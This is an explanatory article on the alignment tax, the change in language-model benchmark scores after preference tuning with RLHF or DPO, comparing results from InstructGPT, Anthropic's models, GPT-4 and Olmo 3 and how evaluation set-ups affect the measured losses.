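# The alignment tax on standard language benchmarks: why scores fall after preference tuning

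## Preference tuning, benchmark scores and the alignment tax

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Developers turn such a model into an assistant through several stages of training. In one of the later stages, preference tuning, the model learns from judgements of which of two or more answers is better. Most people find the resulting answers more useful, but preference tuning can also lower the model's scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of skills such as reading comprehension, translation and question answering. Researchers call this loss of ability, or at least of measured ability, the alignment tax, because it results from alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

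### From pretraining to preference tuning

Training starts with pretraining on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. At each position, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting pretrained or "base" model continues text. Lambert (2025) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Asked to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through the later training stages, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models contain the relevant knowledge. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the difference to the training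 objective, describing the likelihood of text as "largely orthogonal" to helpfulness, honesty and safety.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The model trains on example answers with the same next-token loss as in pretraining, but computed only on the answer tokens. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the assistant it made from its pretrained model GPT-3. The training set held about 13,000 prompts, with answers written by hired labelers.

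Writing good answers is slow, and it is often easier to say which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) exploits this. Labelers compare answers that the model has generated, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single number as its score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the reward model's loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as

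$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the answer the labeler chose and $y_l$ the answer the labeler rejected. $D$ is the collection of such comparisons and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it. The reward model, with parameters $\phi$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ the score $r_\phi(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer the first answer. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

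With the reward model in hand, developers tune the language model itself. The model draws a prompt and generates an answer, and the answer earns

$$R(x,y)=r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The first term is the reward model's score. In the second, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which tuning started. The log of their ratio, averaged over the tuned model's own answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the term is called the KL penalty. The number $\beta$ sets its strength. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02, which is light. An answer that has become 22,000 times as probable as it was under the reference model has a log ratio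 of 10 and loses 0.2 points of reward. The penalty also applies only to prompts in the tuning set, so it does not directly limit changes in the model's output on other kinds of text, including benchmark questions.

Early RLHF raises this reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO makes the tokens of better-than-expected answers more probable and those of worse-than-expected answers less probable, and it limits how much any single update can gain by changing a token's probability. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on about 31,000 customer prompts.

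Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the KL-penalised objective has a known best solution: the ideal model takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, this equation expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from the reward of another, and subtraction is all that the Bradley–Terry model needs. Substituting into the reward-model loss gives

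$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

where $h_\theta(x,y)$ is the log ratio from the KL penalty, $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, and the other symbols are as before. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the preference margin: how much more the tuned model, compared with the reference model, favours the chosen answer over the rejected one.

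This loss can improve without the chosen answer becoming more probable. Suppose the chosen answer's probability falls to half of what it was, and the rejected answer's falls to a hundredth. The margin is then $\beta(\log 0.5-\log 0.01)$, or about $3.9\beta$, so the loss has improved although both answers have become less probable. In the experiments of *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), on a 4-billion-parameter model trained with a variant of DPO, the suppression of rejected answers accounted for at least 96% of the growth in the margin. That share may differ elsewhere, because an added SFT term kept the probability of the chosen answers steady and the synthetic preference pairs were easy to tell apart.

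By 2026 preference tuning had become one of many training stages. Lambert describes recipes that add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the reward model with an automatic check of the answer, for example to a mathematics problem. Lambert also describes recipes that train about a dozen specialist models and then distil them into one.

### What a benchmark item looks like and how it earns its score

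DROP is a reading-comprehension benchmark that consists of questions about short passages. In a sample item that Ouyang and colleagues print, the passage gives the share of a city's people in each of five age groups. Those aged 18 to 24 make up 55.2%, those aged 25 to 44 make up 15.3%, and none of the other three groups exceeds 12.0%. The question is which age group had the second most people. The model has to generate the expected answer, "25 to 44", in its own words.

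*SQuAD* (2016), which introduced another reading-comprehension benchmark, defines two common ways to grade a generated answer. Exact match gives full credit if the answer is identical to a reference answer and none otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". If an item has several reference answers, F1 counts the best match.

Take the answer "The 25 to 44 age group". Without the article it has five words, and three of them appear in the three-word reference. Precision, the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, is 3/5. Recall, the share of the reference's words that are in the answer, is 3/3. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

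$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\times 0.6\times 1}{0.6+1}=0.75$$

Exact match gives the same answer zero. A longer reply, "The second largest age group was 25 to 44, with 15.3% of the population", is just as correct, but it has twelve countable words, so its precision is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.4. People also lost points this way when the SQuAD researchers graded one human answer to each question against the others. The human answers scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, and the mismatches were mostly over inessential words, such as whether to write "monsoon trough" or "movement of the monsoon trough". Translation benchmarks have a comparable measure, BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation.

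A model can be scored on a multiple-choice item without generating any text. HellaSwag gives the opening of a scene and four continuations. One item describes people water-skiing behind a boat and breaks off at "Next,". In one continuation, a person surfs on the boat's waves; in another, the boat slows down and two people fall onto a rock surface. The evaluator feeds each continuation to the model, reads off the probability of every token in it, and averages the logarithms of those probabilities, so that long continuations don't lose merely because they contain more tokens. The continuation with the highest average is taken as the model's choice. (The appendix to the InstructGPT paper has "lowest", which must be a mistake.)

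Evaluators can compare option probabilities in several ways, which can produce different scores. They can use the probabilities of the full option texts or only of the letters A to D, and some also correct for how likely an option is on its own. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), a study of benchmark set-ups for base models, computes each option's log-likelihood once after the question and once after an empty context. The difference shows how much the question raised the option's probability. According to Lambert, comparing probabilities is more common for pretrained models, which have not learned a question-and-answer format, while exact match on generated text is standard for models later in training. Comparing a probability-based score from before preference tuning with an exact-match score from after it would not measure an alignment tax, because the scoring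 method would have changed as well as the model.

The evaluator also has to choose a prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains the item and perhaps an instruction such as "Answer each question using information in the preceding passage". A few-shot prompt puts some solved items before it. Ouyang and colleagues added four passages with questions for DROP and fifteen paragraphs for HellaSwag. The examples don't change the model's parameters, but they show it what the task is and what an answer should look like. A model that would otherwise have given the correct answer in a full sentence may then give only the phrase. Small choices like these affect scores enough that *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) lists sensitivity to the set-up among the field's main methodological problems. The paper is by the developers of the Language Model Evaluation Harness,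 which many groups use to run benchmarks.

### The tax as a difference between two scores

The alignment tax on a benchmark is the score before preference tuning minus the score after it:

$$\text{tax}=S_{\text{before}}-S_{\text{after}}$$

Both scores must come from the same items, prompt and grading rule, on a benchmark that the tuning did not target. If the score rises after tuning, the tax is negative and is called an alignment bonus.

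The formula doesn't specify which model is the "before" model. Strictly, it is the one that entered preference tuning, usually the SFT model. Much of the literature subtracts from the pretrained model's score instead, so the result also includes the effect of SFT. Ouyang and colleagues reported scores for all three models in InstructGPT, which show how much this choice matters. The table gives three cases for the largest size, 175 billion parameters, with plain PPO. DROP figures are F1 in per cent, and HellaSwag figures are per cent correct.

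| Benchmark and prompt | GPT-3 (pretrained) | SFT | PPO | Tax from GPT-3 | Tax from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 14.45 | 2.71 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 7.49 | 8.07 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 3.2 | −1.8 |

On zero-shot DROP, the score fell 14 points from GPT-3 to the PPO model, and four fifths of that fall happened at the SFT stage, before RLHF. With four worked examples in the prompt, the SFT model did as well as GPT-3, and the whole loss came between SFT and PPO. On HellaSwag, the PPO model scored 3.2 points below GPT-3 but 1.8 points above the SFT model. With 10,042 items, each of these scores has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the gain over SFT is larger than chance in the choice of questions would readily produce.

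The last column is only approximate, because the SFT model in the table is not the one the PPO models started from. The model in the table trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs (passes through the data). The PPO models started from an SFT model trained for two epochs on the demonstrations with 10% pretraining text mixed in, and the results table has no scores for it. Because of that pretraining text, the starting model may have kept more of GPT-3's ability than the model in the table. In that case, the tax of preference tuning itself on zero-shot DROP was larger than 2.71 points.

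These models date from 2022, and the baseline has become harder to choose since. After pretraining, a 2026 model goes through SFT, preference tuning, reinforcement learning on checkable answers and often distillation, so a difference in scores between the pretrained and final versions does not show that preference tuning was the cause. Isolating its effect requires checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from just before and just after the preference stage.

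### How the term acquired its meaning

The first measurements under the name "alignment tax" tested prompting, not preference tuning. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tried to make a model helpful, honest and harmless by prompting alone. They put 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in total, before every query. The baseline was clear because they could remove the prompt and test the same model without it.

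Under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", Askell and colleagues reported both losses and gains. On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt made small models clearly worse and models of 13 and 52 billion parameters better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every model size, as did training its effect into the model's parameters. They also noticed that the formatting of the Lambada questions changed the score by much more than the prompt did, an early sign that the way a question is presented can affect scores more than an alignment tax of a few points.

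Ouyang and colleagues applied the term "alignment tax" to RLHF the following year. After PPO, InstructGPT scored below GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including SQuAD, DROP, HellaSwag and a French-to-English translation test. They called this an alignment tax because aligning the model had led to "lower performance on certain tasks that we may care about". They worried that if aligned models are less capable on tasks that matter to users, people have a reason to use unaligned ones, and an alignment method with a high tax may not be adopted. They reduced most of the losses by mixing pretraining text into PPO, a form of replay, and on that basis judged RLHF to be a low-tax technique.

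Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT team, then divided the idea into three in the essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline, which Leike takes to be the pretrained model. A development tax is the money and labour spent on alignment, including researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. This was about nine months for GPT-3 and had fallen to about three by the time of the essay. Benchmark scores measure only the performance tax.

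A drop in benchmark points is hard to interpret, since nobody knows how much seven points of F1 matter. Leike proposed measuring the performance tax as the extra compute an aligned model needs at inference time to match the baseline's performance. If the aligned model must always generate two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned model, it needs twice the compute, and the tax is 100%. In a second example, the model needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, and Leike puts the tax at 40%. By Leike's own definition it should be 30%, because only three of the four answers are extra. The measure is practical for a company that pays for compute by the hour. But it assumes that more attempts can restore the score and that something can pick out the best attempt, and neither is certain when the model has really lost an ability.

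Leike also pointed out that benchmarks measure only part of the tax. Pretrained models are hard to use, and on prompts from customers, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with examples in its prompt. The same kind of training therefore had a heavily negative tax when measured by usefulness to those customers, but a positive one on several benchmarks.

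Writers on AI risk use the term more broadly still, for any cost of making an AI system aligned. The *alignment tax* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion takes place, describes a worst case in which people must either deploy an unaligned system or give up the benefits of AI altogether, but it presents a milder outcome as more likely. Work on language models still uses the narrower sense, which now covers DPO as well as PPO. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each method for choosing DPO training pairs on both the gain in alignment and how much the model forgets. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* calls the tax "task-selective" because, after the same DPO training, its model stayed within five points of its earlier score on an extraction task, lost a little on a task with JSON (a structured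 data format), and did far worse on a routing task.

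## How large the declines have been

The best-known declines are from InstructGPT in 2022, which lost more than a third of its score on one public benchmark and nearly a third on another. The changes measured since then are mostly smaller, and many are gains. Because these measurements start from different baselines and mostly use different tests, they do not show that the declines have steadily shrunk over time.

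### InstructGPT in 2022

Ouyang and colleagues ran the same tests on GPT-3 and on models tuned with plain PPO, which mixes in no pretraining text. The table gives results for the largest size, 175 billion parameters, and shows declines as negative numbers, so an alignment tax of 20 points appears as −20. SQuADv2 is SQuAD with added questions that cannot be answered from the passage. In QuAC, the model answers a series of questions about one passage, as in a conversation. In the Winograd test, it identifies which person a pronoun refers to. In SST, it judges whether a snippet of text, such as a line from a film review, is positive or negative, and in RTE, it judges whether a conclusion follows from a passage.

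| Benchmark (measure) | Items | GPT-3, zero-shot | PPO, zero-shot | Change | GPT-3, few-shot | PPO, few-shot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 11,873 | 64.30 | 43.68 | −20.62 | 69.75 | 51.95 | −17.80 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 1,500 | 38.92 | 24.16 | −14.76 | 39.93 | 26.58 | −13.35 |
| QuAC (F1) | 7,306 | 42.55 | 34.52 | −8.03 | 45.38 | 36.00 | −9.38 |
| Winograd (% correct) | 104 | 74.0 | 68.3 | −5.7 | 79.8 | 65.4 | −14.4 |
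| HellaSwag (% correct) | 10,042 | 78.1 | 74.3 | −3.8 | 79.1 | 75.9 | −3.2 |
| SST (% correct) | 872 | 89.8 | 92.0 | +2.2 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| RTE (% correct) | 277 | 56.3 | 70.4 | +14.1 | 61.4 | 71.1 | +9.7 |

The heavy losses are in reading comprehension and translation. Worked examples in the prompt did little to prevent them. Even with fifteen sample translations, the PPO model scored 13 BLEU points below GPT-3. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark, the loss was under four points.

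Some of the other rows reflect changes on very few questions. The zero-shot fall on the Winograd test, for example, amounts to six questions. On RTE, GPT-3 was right 56% of the time when guessing would give 50%, so the gain there came from learning a task it could barely do before. The rise on SST depends on the prompt. In the smallest models, with 1.3 billion parameters, the zero-shot score rose from 59.2% to 81.7% after PPO, but the score with examples in the prompt fell from 84.2% to 79.4%. GPT-3 could already judge the tone of a review when given examples, and PPO seems to have added the ability to work out the task from the instruction alone.

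Summarisation improved too. On news articles, ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, went from 0.196 to 0.227. (The published results have exactly the same twelve figures for summaries of Reddit posts, so one of the two rows is presumably a copying error.)

The published SFT scores can't be used to divide the losses between supervised fine-tuning and PPO because, as with the DROP scores, the PPO models did not start from the published SFT models. For example, zero-shot SQuADv2 scores fell 7 points from GPT-3 (64.30) to the published SFT model (57.67), and the PPO model scored 14 points lower still (43.68), but those differences don't measure the separate effects of SFT and PPO.

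Subtracting the SFT score from the PPO score can be badly misleading, as the smallest models show. At 1.3 billion parameters, the SFT model scored 36.88 on SQuADv2 and the PPO model 45.37. This 8.5-point difference is more likely to reflect damage to the published SFT model from sixteen passes over the demonstrations, which the PPO model never went through, than a benefit from PPO. Ouyang and colleagues found that SFT models overfit the demonstrations after a single pass, as measured by held-out loss, but they trained for longer because doing so improved the reward model's scores and the labelers' ratings.

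The comparison from GPT-3 to PPO is sound, but it covers both steps together. For the largest model, if PPO's true starting point scored between GPT-3 and the published SFT model, PPO's own tax was roughly 14 to 21 points on SQuADv2 and 13 to 15 on translation. That assumption is plausible, but Ouyang and colleagues published no benchmark scores for the starting model that would confirm it.

Developers now typically report smaller losses. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for four open models before and after preference tuning. On 15 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following, the largest fall was 3.3 points.

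### Anthropic's models: losses in small ones, gains in large ones

A second set of measurements from 2022 gave the opposite result. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared pretrained models of many sizes with versions trained by RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the effect of an assistant prompt into the model's parameters. They used no human-written example answers and no replay.

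Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven tests: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), Lambada, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, the easy and hard halves of the science test ARC, and TriviaQA. In small models the average fell after RLHF, a drop they described as "severe 'alignment taxes'". At 13 and 52 billion parameters, the average rose on zero-shot prompts and stayed level on few-shot prompts. TriviaQA, which consists of open-ended trivia questions, was the only test on which the large models did not improve. The paper presents these results in graphs and has no table of scores like OpenAI's.

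RLHF improved the large models' scores with zero-shot prompts, but the gain disappeared with few-shot prompts, which include a few worked examples. If RLHF had made the models more knowledgeable, the gain should have remained. Its disappearance suggests that RLHF taught them something the examples would have supplied anyway.

Programming results were similar. Bai and colleagues applied the same RLHF to models that had been further trained on Python code, although the feedback data contained hardly any code. On HumanEval, in which the model completes a Python function from its description and the evaluator runs the result, RLHF lowered the scores of small models and raised those of large ones. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they tried five sampling temperatures and two settings for discarding unlikely tokens, and kept each model's best score so that a poor setting would not put either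 at a disadvantage. The RLHF model scored higher whether it had one attempt at each problem or a hundred. The gains were modest, and adding a couple of code examples to the base model's prompt worked slightly better than RLHF. RLHF gave no advantage when the prompt contained buggy code.

Bai and colleagues suggested that RLHF did so little harm to their large models partly because larger models forget less when they train on something new, as earlier work had found. They also warned that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions. But their experiment did not isolate the effect of model size. The human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the text was closer to what large models write than what small ones do. They also listed the answer options in the multiple-choice prompts, which they noted tends to raise the scores of large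 models and lower those of small ones.

The threshold has not held as a general rule. Both 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 improved on most benchmarks at the preference stage, although they are smaller than the 13 billion parameters at which Bai and colleagues reported gains.

### GPT-4's exam scores

OpenAI repeated the comparison for GPT-4 using exams written for people. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the scores of the pretrained model and the RLHF model on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, including the LSAT for law school applicants, Advanced Placement exams for American high school students and three sommelier tests. The average score was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it. Scores rose on thirteen exams and fell on fifteen.

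Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average. Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, and chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%. Each of these changes amounts to eight questions on a 60-question exam, and chance alone would produce some large swings among 28 exams. The results don't suggest that RLHF reliably harmed any particular subject.

The result is only narrow evidence about the alignment tax. Every question was multiple choice, whereas InstructGPT's largest losses were on tests where the model writes the answer. The baseline is again the pretrained model, so a loss from supervised fine-tuning could have cancelled a gain from RLHF, or the reverse. OpenAI disclosed neither the model's size nor its training method, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-4 avoided a tax because it was large or because OpenAI used replay.

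Much of this uncertainty would disappear if developers released the checkpoints between training stages, but many don't. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of factual accuracy, used Olmo 3 because the intermediate checkpoints of Qwen 3 Instruct, a popular open-weight model, were not available.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The Allen Institute for AI and its university partners released Olmo 3 at the end of 2025 with its training data and a checkpoint from every stage. The release has two lines of models, each with a 7-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter version. Think models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. All four models went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with mostly automatic checks of the answers. Subtracting the SFT checkpoint's score from the DPO checkpoint's score therefore gives the effect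 of preference tuning alone, which no one could calculate for InstructGPT or GPT-4.

For Think, Ettinger and colleagues built 200,000 preference pairs, using Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters to generate the chosen answers and Qwen 3 with 0.6 billion to generate the rejected ones, assuming that the bigger model's answer is better. They call this approach delta learning, because the useful signal is the difference in quality within a pair. For Instruct, they used the same approach with the models' thinking mode switched off, and added multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model.

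This table gives the change in score from SFT to DPO, in points. As before, a minus sign means a fall.

| Benchmark | Think 7B | Think 32B | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | −2.0 | +0.3 | +14.5 | +12.2 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | +5.0 | +2.5 | +16.8 | +22.5 |
| AIME 2025 | +5.1 | +4.5 | +13.2 | +15.1 |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | +2.7 | +2.1 | +8.4 | +17.8 |
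| BigBenchHard (mixed reasoning) | −0.4 | +0.3 | +18.3 | +13.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | +2.7 | +4.0 | +10.4 | +20.5 |
| AGI Eval English (entrance exams) | +1.9 | +1.9 | +4.8 | +7.7 |
| HumanEvalPlus (Python) | +3.2 | +1.6 | +3.1 | +4.9 |
| MBPP+ (Python) | −0.2 | +0.5 | −0.6 | +2.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (contest programming) | +7.3 | +6.1 | −1.2 | +14.2 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | −2.0 | −3.3 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
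| IFBench (exact instructions) | −1.7 | −2.6 | +1.9 | +6.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | −0.1 | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | +3.9 | +3.9 | +4.2 | +4.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +2.8 | +1.9 | +7.9 | +6.6 |
| Mean of the 15 | +1.9 | +1.6 | +6.9 | +10.0 |

Of the 60 changes, 48 are gains and 12 are falls. The tax was small even though the tuning noticeably altered the models. On AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to judge the quality of chat answers, DPO raised the win rate by 7 to 10 points for Think and by 22 to 28 points for Instruct.

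Several of the falls are too small to mean anything. Ettinger and colleagues measured how much scores vary when the same model repeats the same test. The standard deviation is about 0.25 points on MATH, 0.9 on IFEval and 1.5 on GPQA. The 7-billion-parameter scores are averages of three runs, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 0.2 on MATH and 0.7 on IFEval. By that measure, the changes of −0.1 on MMLU and −0.4 on BigBenchHard are noise, but the loss on MATH and the smaller Instruct model's loss of 1.2 points on LiveCodeBench are not. These figures cover only the randomness in generating answers. Scores from a second DPO run on the same data might differ by more.

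The loss in mathematics is more surprising, because the tuning prompts included about 19,000 mathematics problems. The smaller Think model's score on MATH fell from 94.4% to 92.4%, so it gave about a third more wrong answers. This was not a general loss of mathematical ability, since the same checkpoint gained five points on both AIME papers, which are much harder, and the larger Think model showed no loss on MATH.

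Both Think models also scored lower on IFEval and IFBench, which test whether a model follows exact instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. Here too the tuning prompts covered the task, with about 23,000 of the 200,000 being of this type. The size of one decline is uncertain because Ettinger and colleagues report two sets of IFEval scores for the larger Think model. Its score falls from 83.9 to 80.6 (3.3 points) in the main results, but from 83.7 to 82.3 (1.4 points) in a separate summary. They state that instruction following improves across the training stages, which is true from start to finish but not of the DPO step in the Think models.

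The very large gains in the Instruct models are somewhat less impressive than they look. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), a study of the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints, reports that the SFT stage of Instruct started from the Think SFT checkpoint rather than the pretrained model, and trained it on about 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces. The Think checkpoint scored 94.4% on MATH. After the extra SFT, the Instruct model scored 65.1%, and DPO then raised its score to 79.6%. That 14.5-point gain recovered about half of what the model had lost when it learned to answer without thinking at length first. Measured from the Think checkpoint, the same DPO model would show a loss of almost 15 points, which would be wrongly attributed to preference tuning.

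Two features of the set-up also favour good results. First, Ettinger and colleagues chose the learning rate and the amount of DPO data by comparing scores on their evaluation suite, which includes these benchmarks. They removed prompts that overlapped with test questions, but picking the best of several checkpoints by test score still inflates the chosen checkpoint's scores. Second, they designed the preference data to improve reasoning, so the gains in mathematics and coding were intended, whereas the alignment tax covers only untargeted benchmarks. PopQA and MMLU are closer to being untargeted, and their scores changed by between −0.1 and +4.8.

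Some independent evidence supports the results on factuality. *Stick to What You Know* tested the smaller Instruct model's checkpoints by breaking long answers into claims and checking each one. The model made more claims that the evidence supported after DPO than after SFT. It also refused more often, a drawback that a count of correct claims doesn't measure.

### What the later stages hide

Comparing only the SFT and final versions of Olmo 3 gives a misleading picture of preference tuning. In the smaller Instruct model, PopQA rose from 16.5 after SFT to 20.7 after DPO, then fell to 14.1 after the final reinforcement learning. The finished model scored 2.4 points below the SFT version, but the entire loss arose after preference tuning had ended. PopQA also fell after DPO in the other three models. The larger Think model lost 5 points between DPO and the first final release, and another point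 when Ettinger and colleagues continued the reinforcement learning for version 3.1.

IFEval shows the opposite error, in which the finished model's score hides a drop after DPO. The smaller Think model's score fell from 77.9 after SFT to 75.9 after DPO, then rose to 88.2 because the last stage trained the model on checkable instructions.

For a developer, the more practical comparison is between finished models trained with and without preference tuning. Ettinger and colleagues gave the smaller Think model 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning after either SFT or DPO. The average score over ten benchmarks was 71.9 without the DPO stage and 74.1 with it. The version with DPO scored higher on eight of the ten, including by 7.5 points on GPQA and 3.6 on BigBenchHard. It scored 0.2 points lower on ZebraLogic and 0.5 lower on IFEval, where DPO had lowered the score by 2 points before reinforcement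 learning. Each figure comes from a single run, so the GPQA gap could be overstated by a few points.

### Which tasks fall, and what size and method change

InstructGPT's worst results came on tests where the model writes an answer and a program counts the words it shares with a reference. Olmo 3's evaluators graded more leniently. They let the model reason first, then extracted the final answer with a search pattern; on PopQA they checked whether the reply contained the reference answer. A wordy answer loses points under F1, which measures word overlap, but not under these rules. Scores on word-overlap tests did not always fall, however. InstructGPT's summaries were also graded by overlap, and their scores rose. Customers' requests for summaries made up about 4% of the prompts in OpenAI's reward-model data, which had no separate category for translation. The pattern of losses is therefore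 consistent with an explanation based on answer format and with one based on the training prompts.

The newer results don't cover the kinds of tasks where the old losses were largest. The Olmo 3 suite for tuned models has no translation test and no reading test with word-by-word grading. Olmo 3's MMLU scores and GPT-4's average exam score either rose or hardly changed, but neither result shows that a current model would keep its score on SQuADv2. The Olmo 3 checkpoints are public, so testing this would take little compute.

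The two 2022 studies disagree about how model size affects the tax. InstructGPT's zero-shot tax on SQuADv2 was 6.6 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 11.2 at 6 billion and 20.6 at 175 billion. On translation, it was 10.8, 9.8 and 14.8 points at the same sizes. The largest PPO model scored below the 6-billion-parameter one on SQuADv2, QuAC and translation, both zero-shot and few-shot. Bai and colleagues found that preference tuning lowered small models' scores and raised large models' scores. The choice of tests explains only part of the disagreement, because on HellaSwag, which both groups used, OpenAI's largest model lost about 4 points while Anthropic's large models gained.

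The difference in reward models may matter, but this is a guess, since neither group tested whether a larger reward model reduces the tax. OpenAI used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three model sizes, so its largest model was trained with a reward model a thirtieth of its size. Anthropic trained reward models as large as 52 billion parameters. In Olmo 3, the larger models had four falls and the smaller ones had eight, but the larger Think model also had the biggest single fall. Greater model size seems to help in some set-ups, but it doesn't guarantee a smaller tax.

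The effect of method is even harder to isolate. Between InstructGPT and Olmo 3, DPO replaced PPO, and a rule based on which model wrote the answer replaced human rankings as the source of preferences. The prompts changed from customer requests to a mixture with many mathematics, code and academic language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues chose the PPO checkpoints that people rated highest, whereas Ettinger and colleagues looked at benchmark scores when choosing the final model. Selecting on benchmarks would by itself tend to make the tax smaller.

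DPO does not by itself prevent declines, as the collapse on the routing task in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* shows. The clearest evidence that the training objective matters comes from a comparison in Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues found that the Think model got worse after more supervised fine-tuning on answers from the large Qwen model, but improved on most benchmarks after DPO training that paired answers from the same Qwen model with much weaker ones.

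## The two explanations and what each predicts

Researchers usually explain the declines in one of two ways. The first is overfitting, in which the model learns the particular comparisons in its training set, including labelling mistakes, better than it learns what people prefer. The second is distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the test data. Under this explanation, the model learns the preferences well enough, but the benchmark contains different tasks or requires answers in a different form. Stated this loosely, either explanation can account for almost any drop in a score, so each must be made precise enough that a measurement could contradict it.

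### Splitting the gap in two

The two accounts can be compared using preference accuracy, which is the share of comparisons in which a model favours the answer the judge chose. A reward model favours the answer it scores higher. A model trained with DPO favours the chosen answer if the preference margin is positive. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

An evaluator could measure this accuracy on three sets of comparisons. $A_{\text{train}}$ is the accuracy on the training comparisons. $A_{\text{fresh}}$ is the accuracy on new comparisons from the same source, with the same kinds of prompts, the same models writing the answers and the same judges. For $A_{\text{bench}}$, the evaluator writes prompts like those in the benchmark, such as passages with questions, collects two answers to each and has the same judges choose. Then

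$$A_{\text{train}}-A_{\text{bench}}=\underbrace{(A_{\text{train}}-A_{\text{fresh}})}_{\text{overfitting}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{fresh}}-A_{\text{bench}})}_{\text{distribution shift}}$$

If accuracy were 80% on the training comparisons, 76% on fresh ones and 61% on the benchmark-like ones, overfitting would account for 4 points of the 19-point gap and distribution shift for the other 15. More comparisons of the same kind could close only the 4-point part. The sets must also be large enough to measure these gaps. With 1,000 fresh comparisons, the 76% would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so an overfitting gap of 1 point would be too small to detect.

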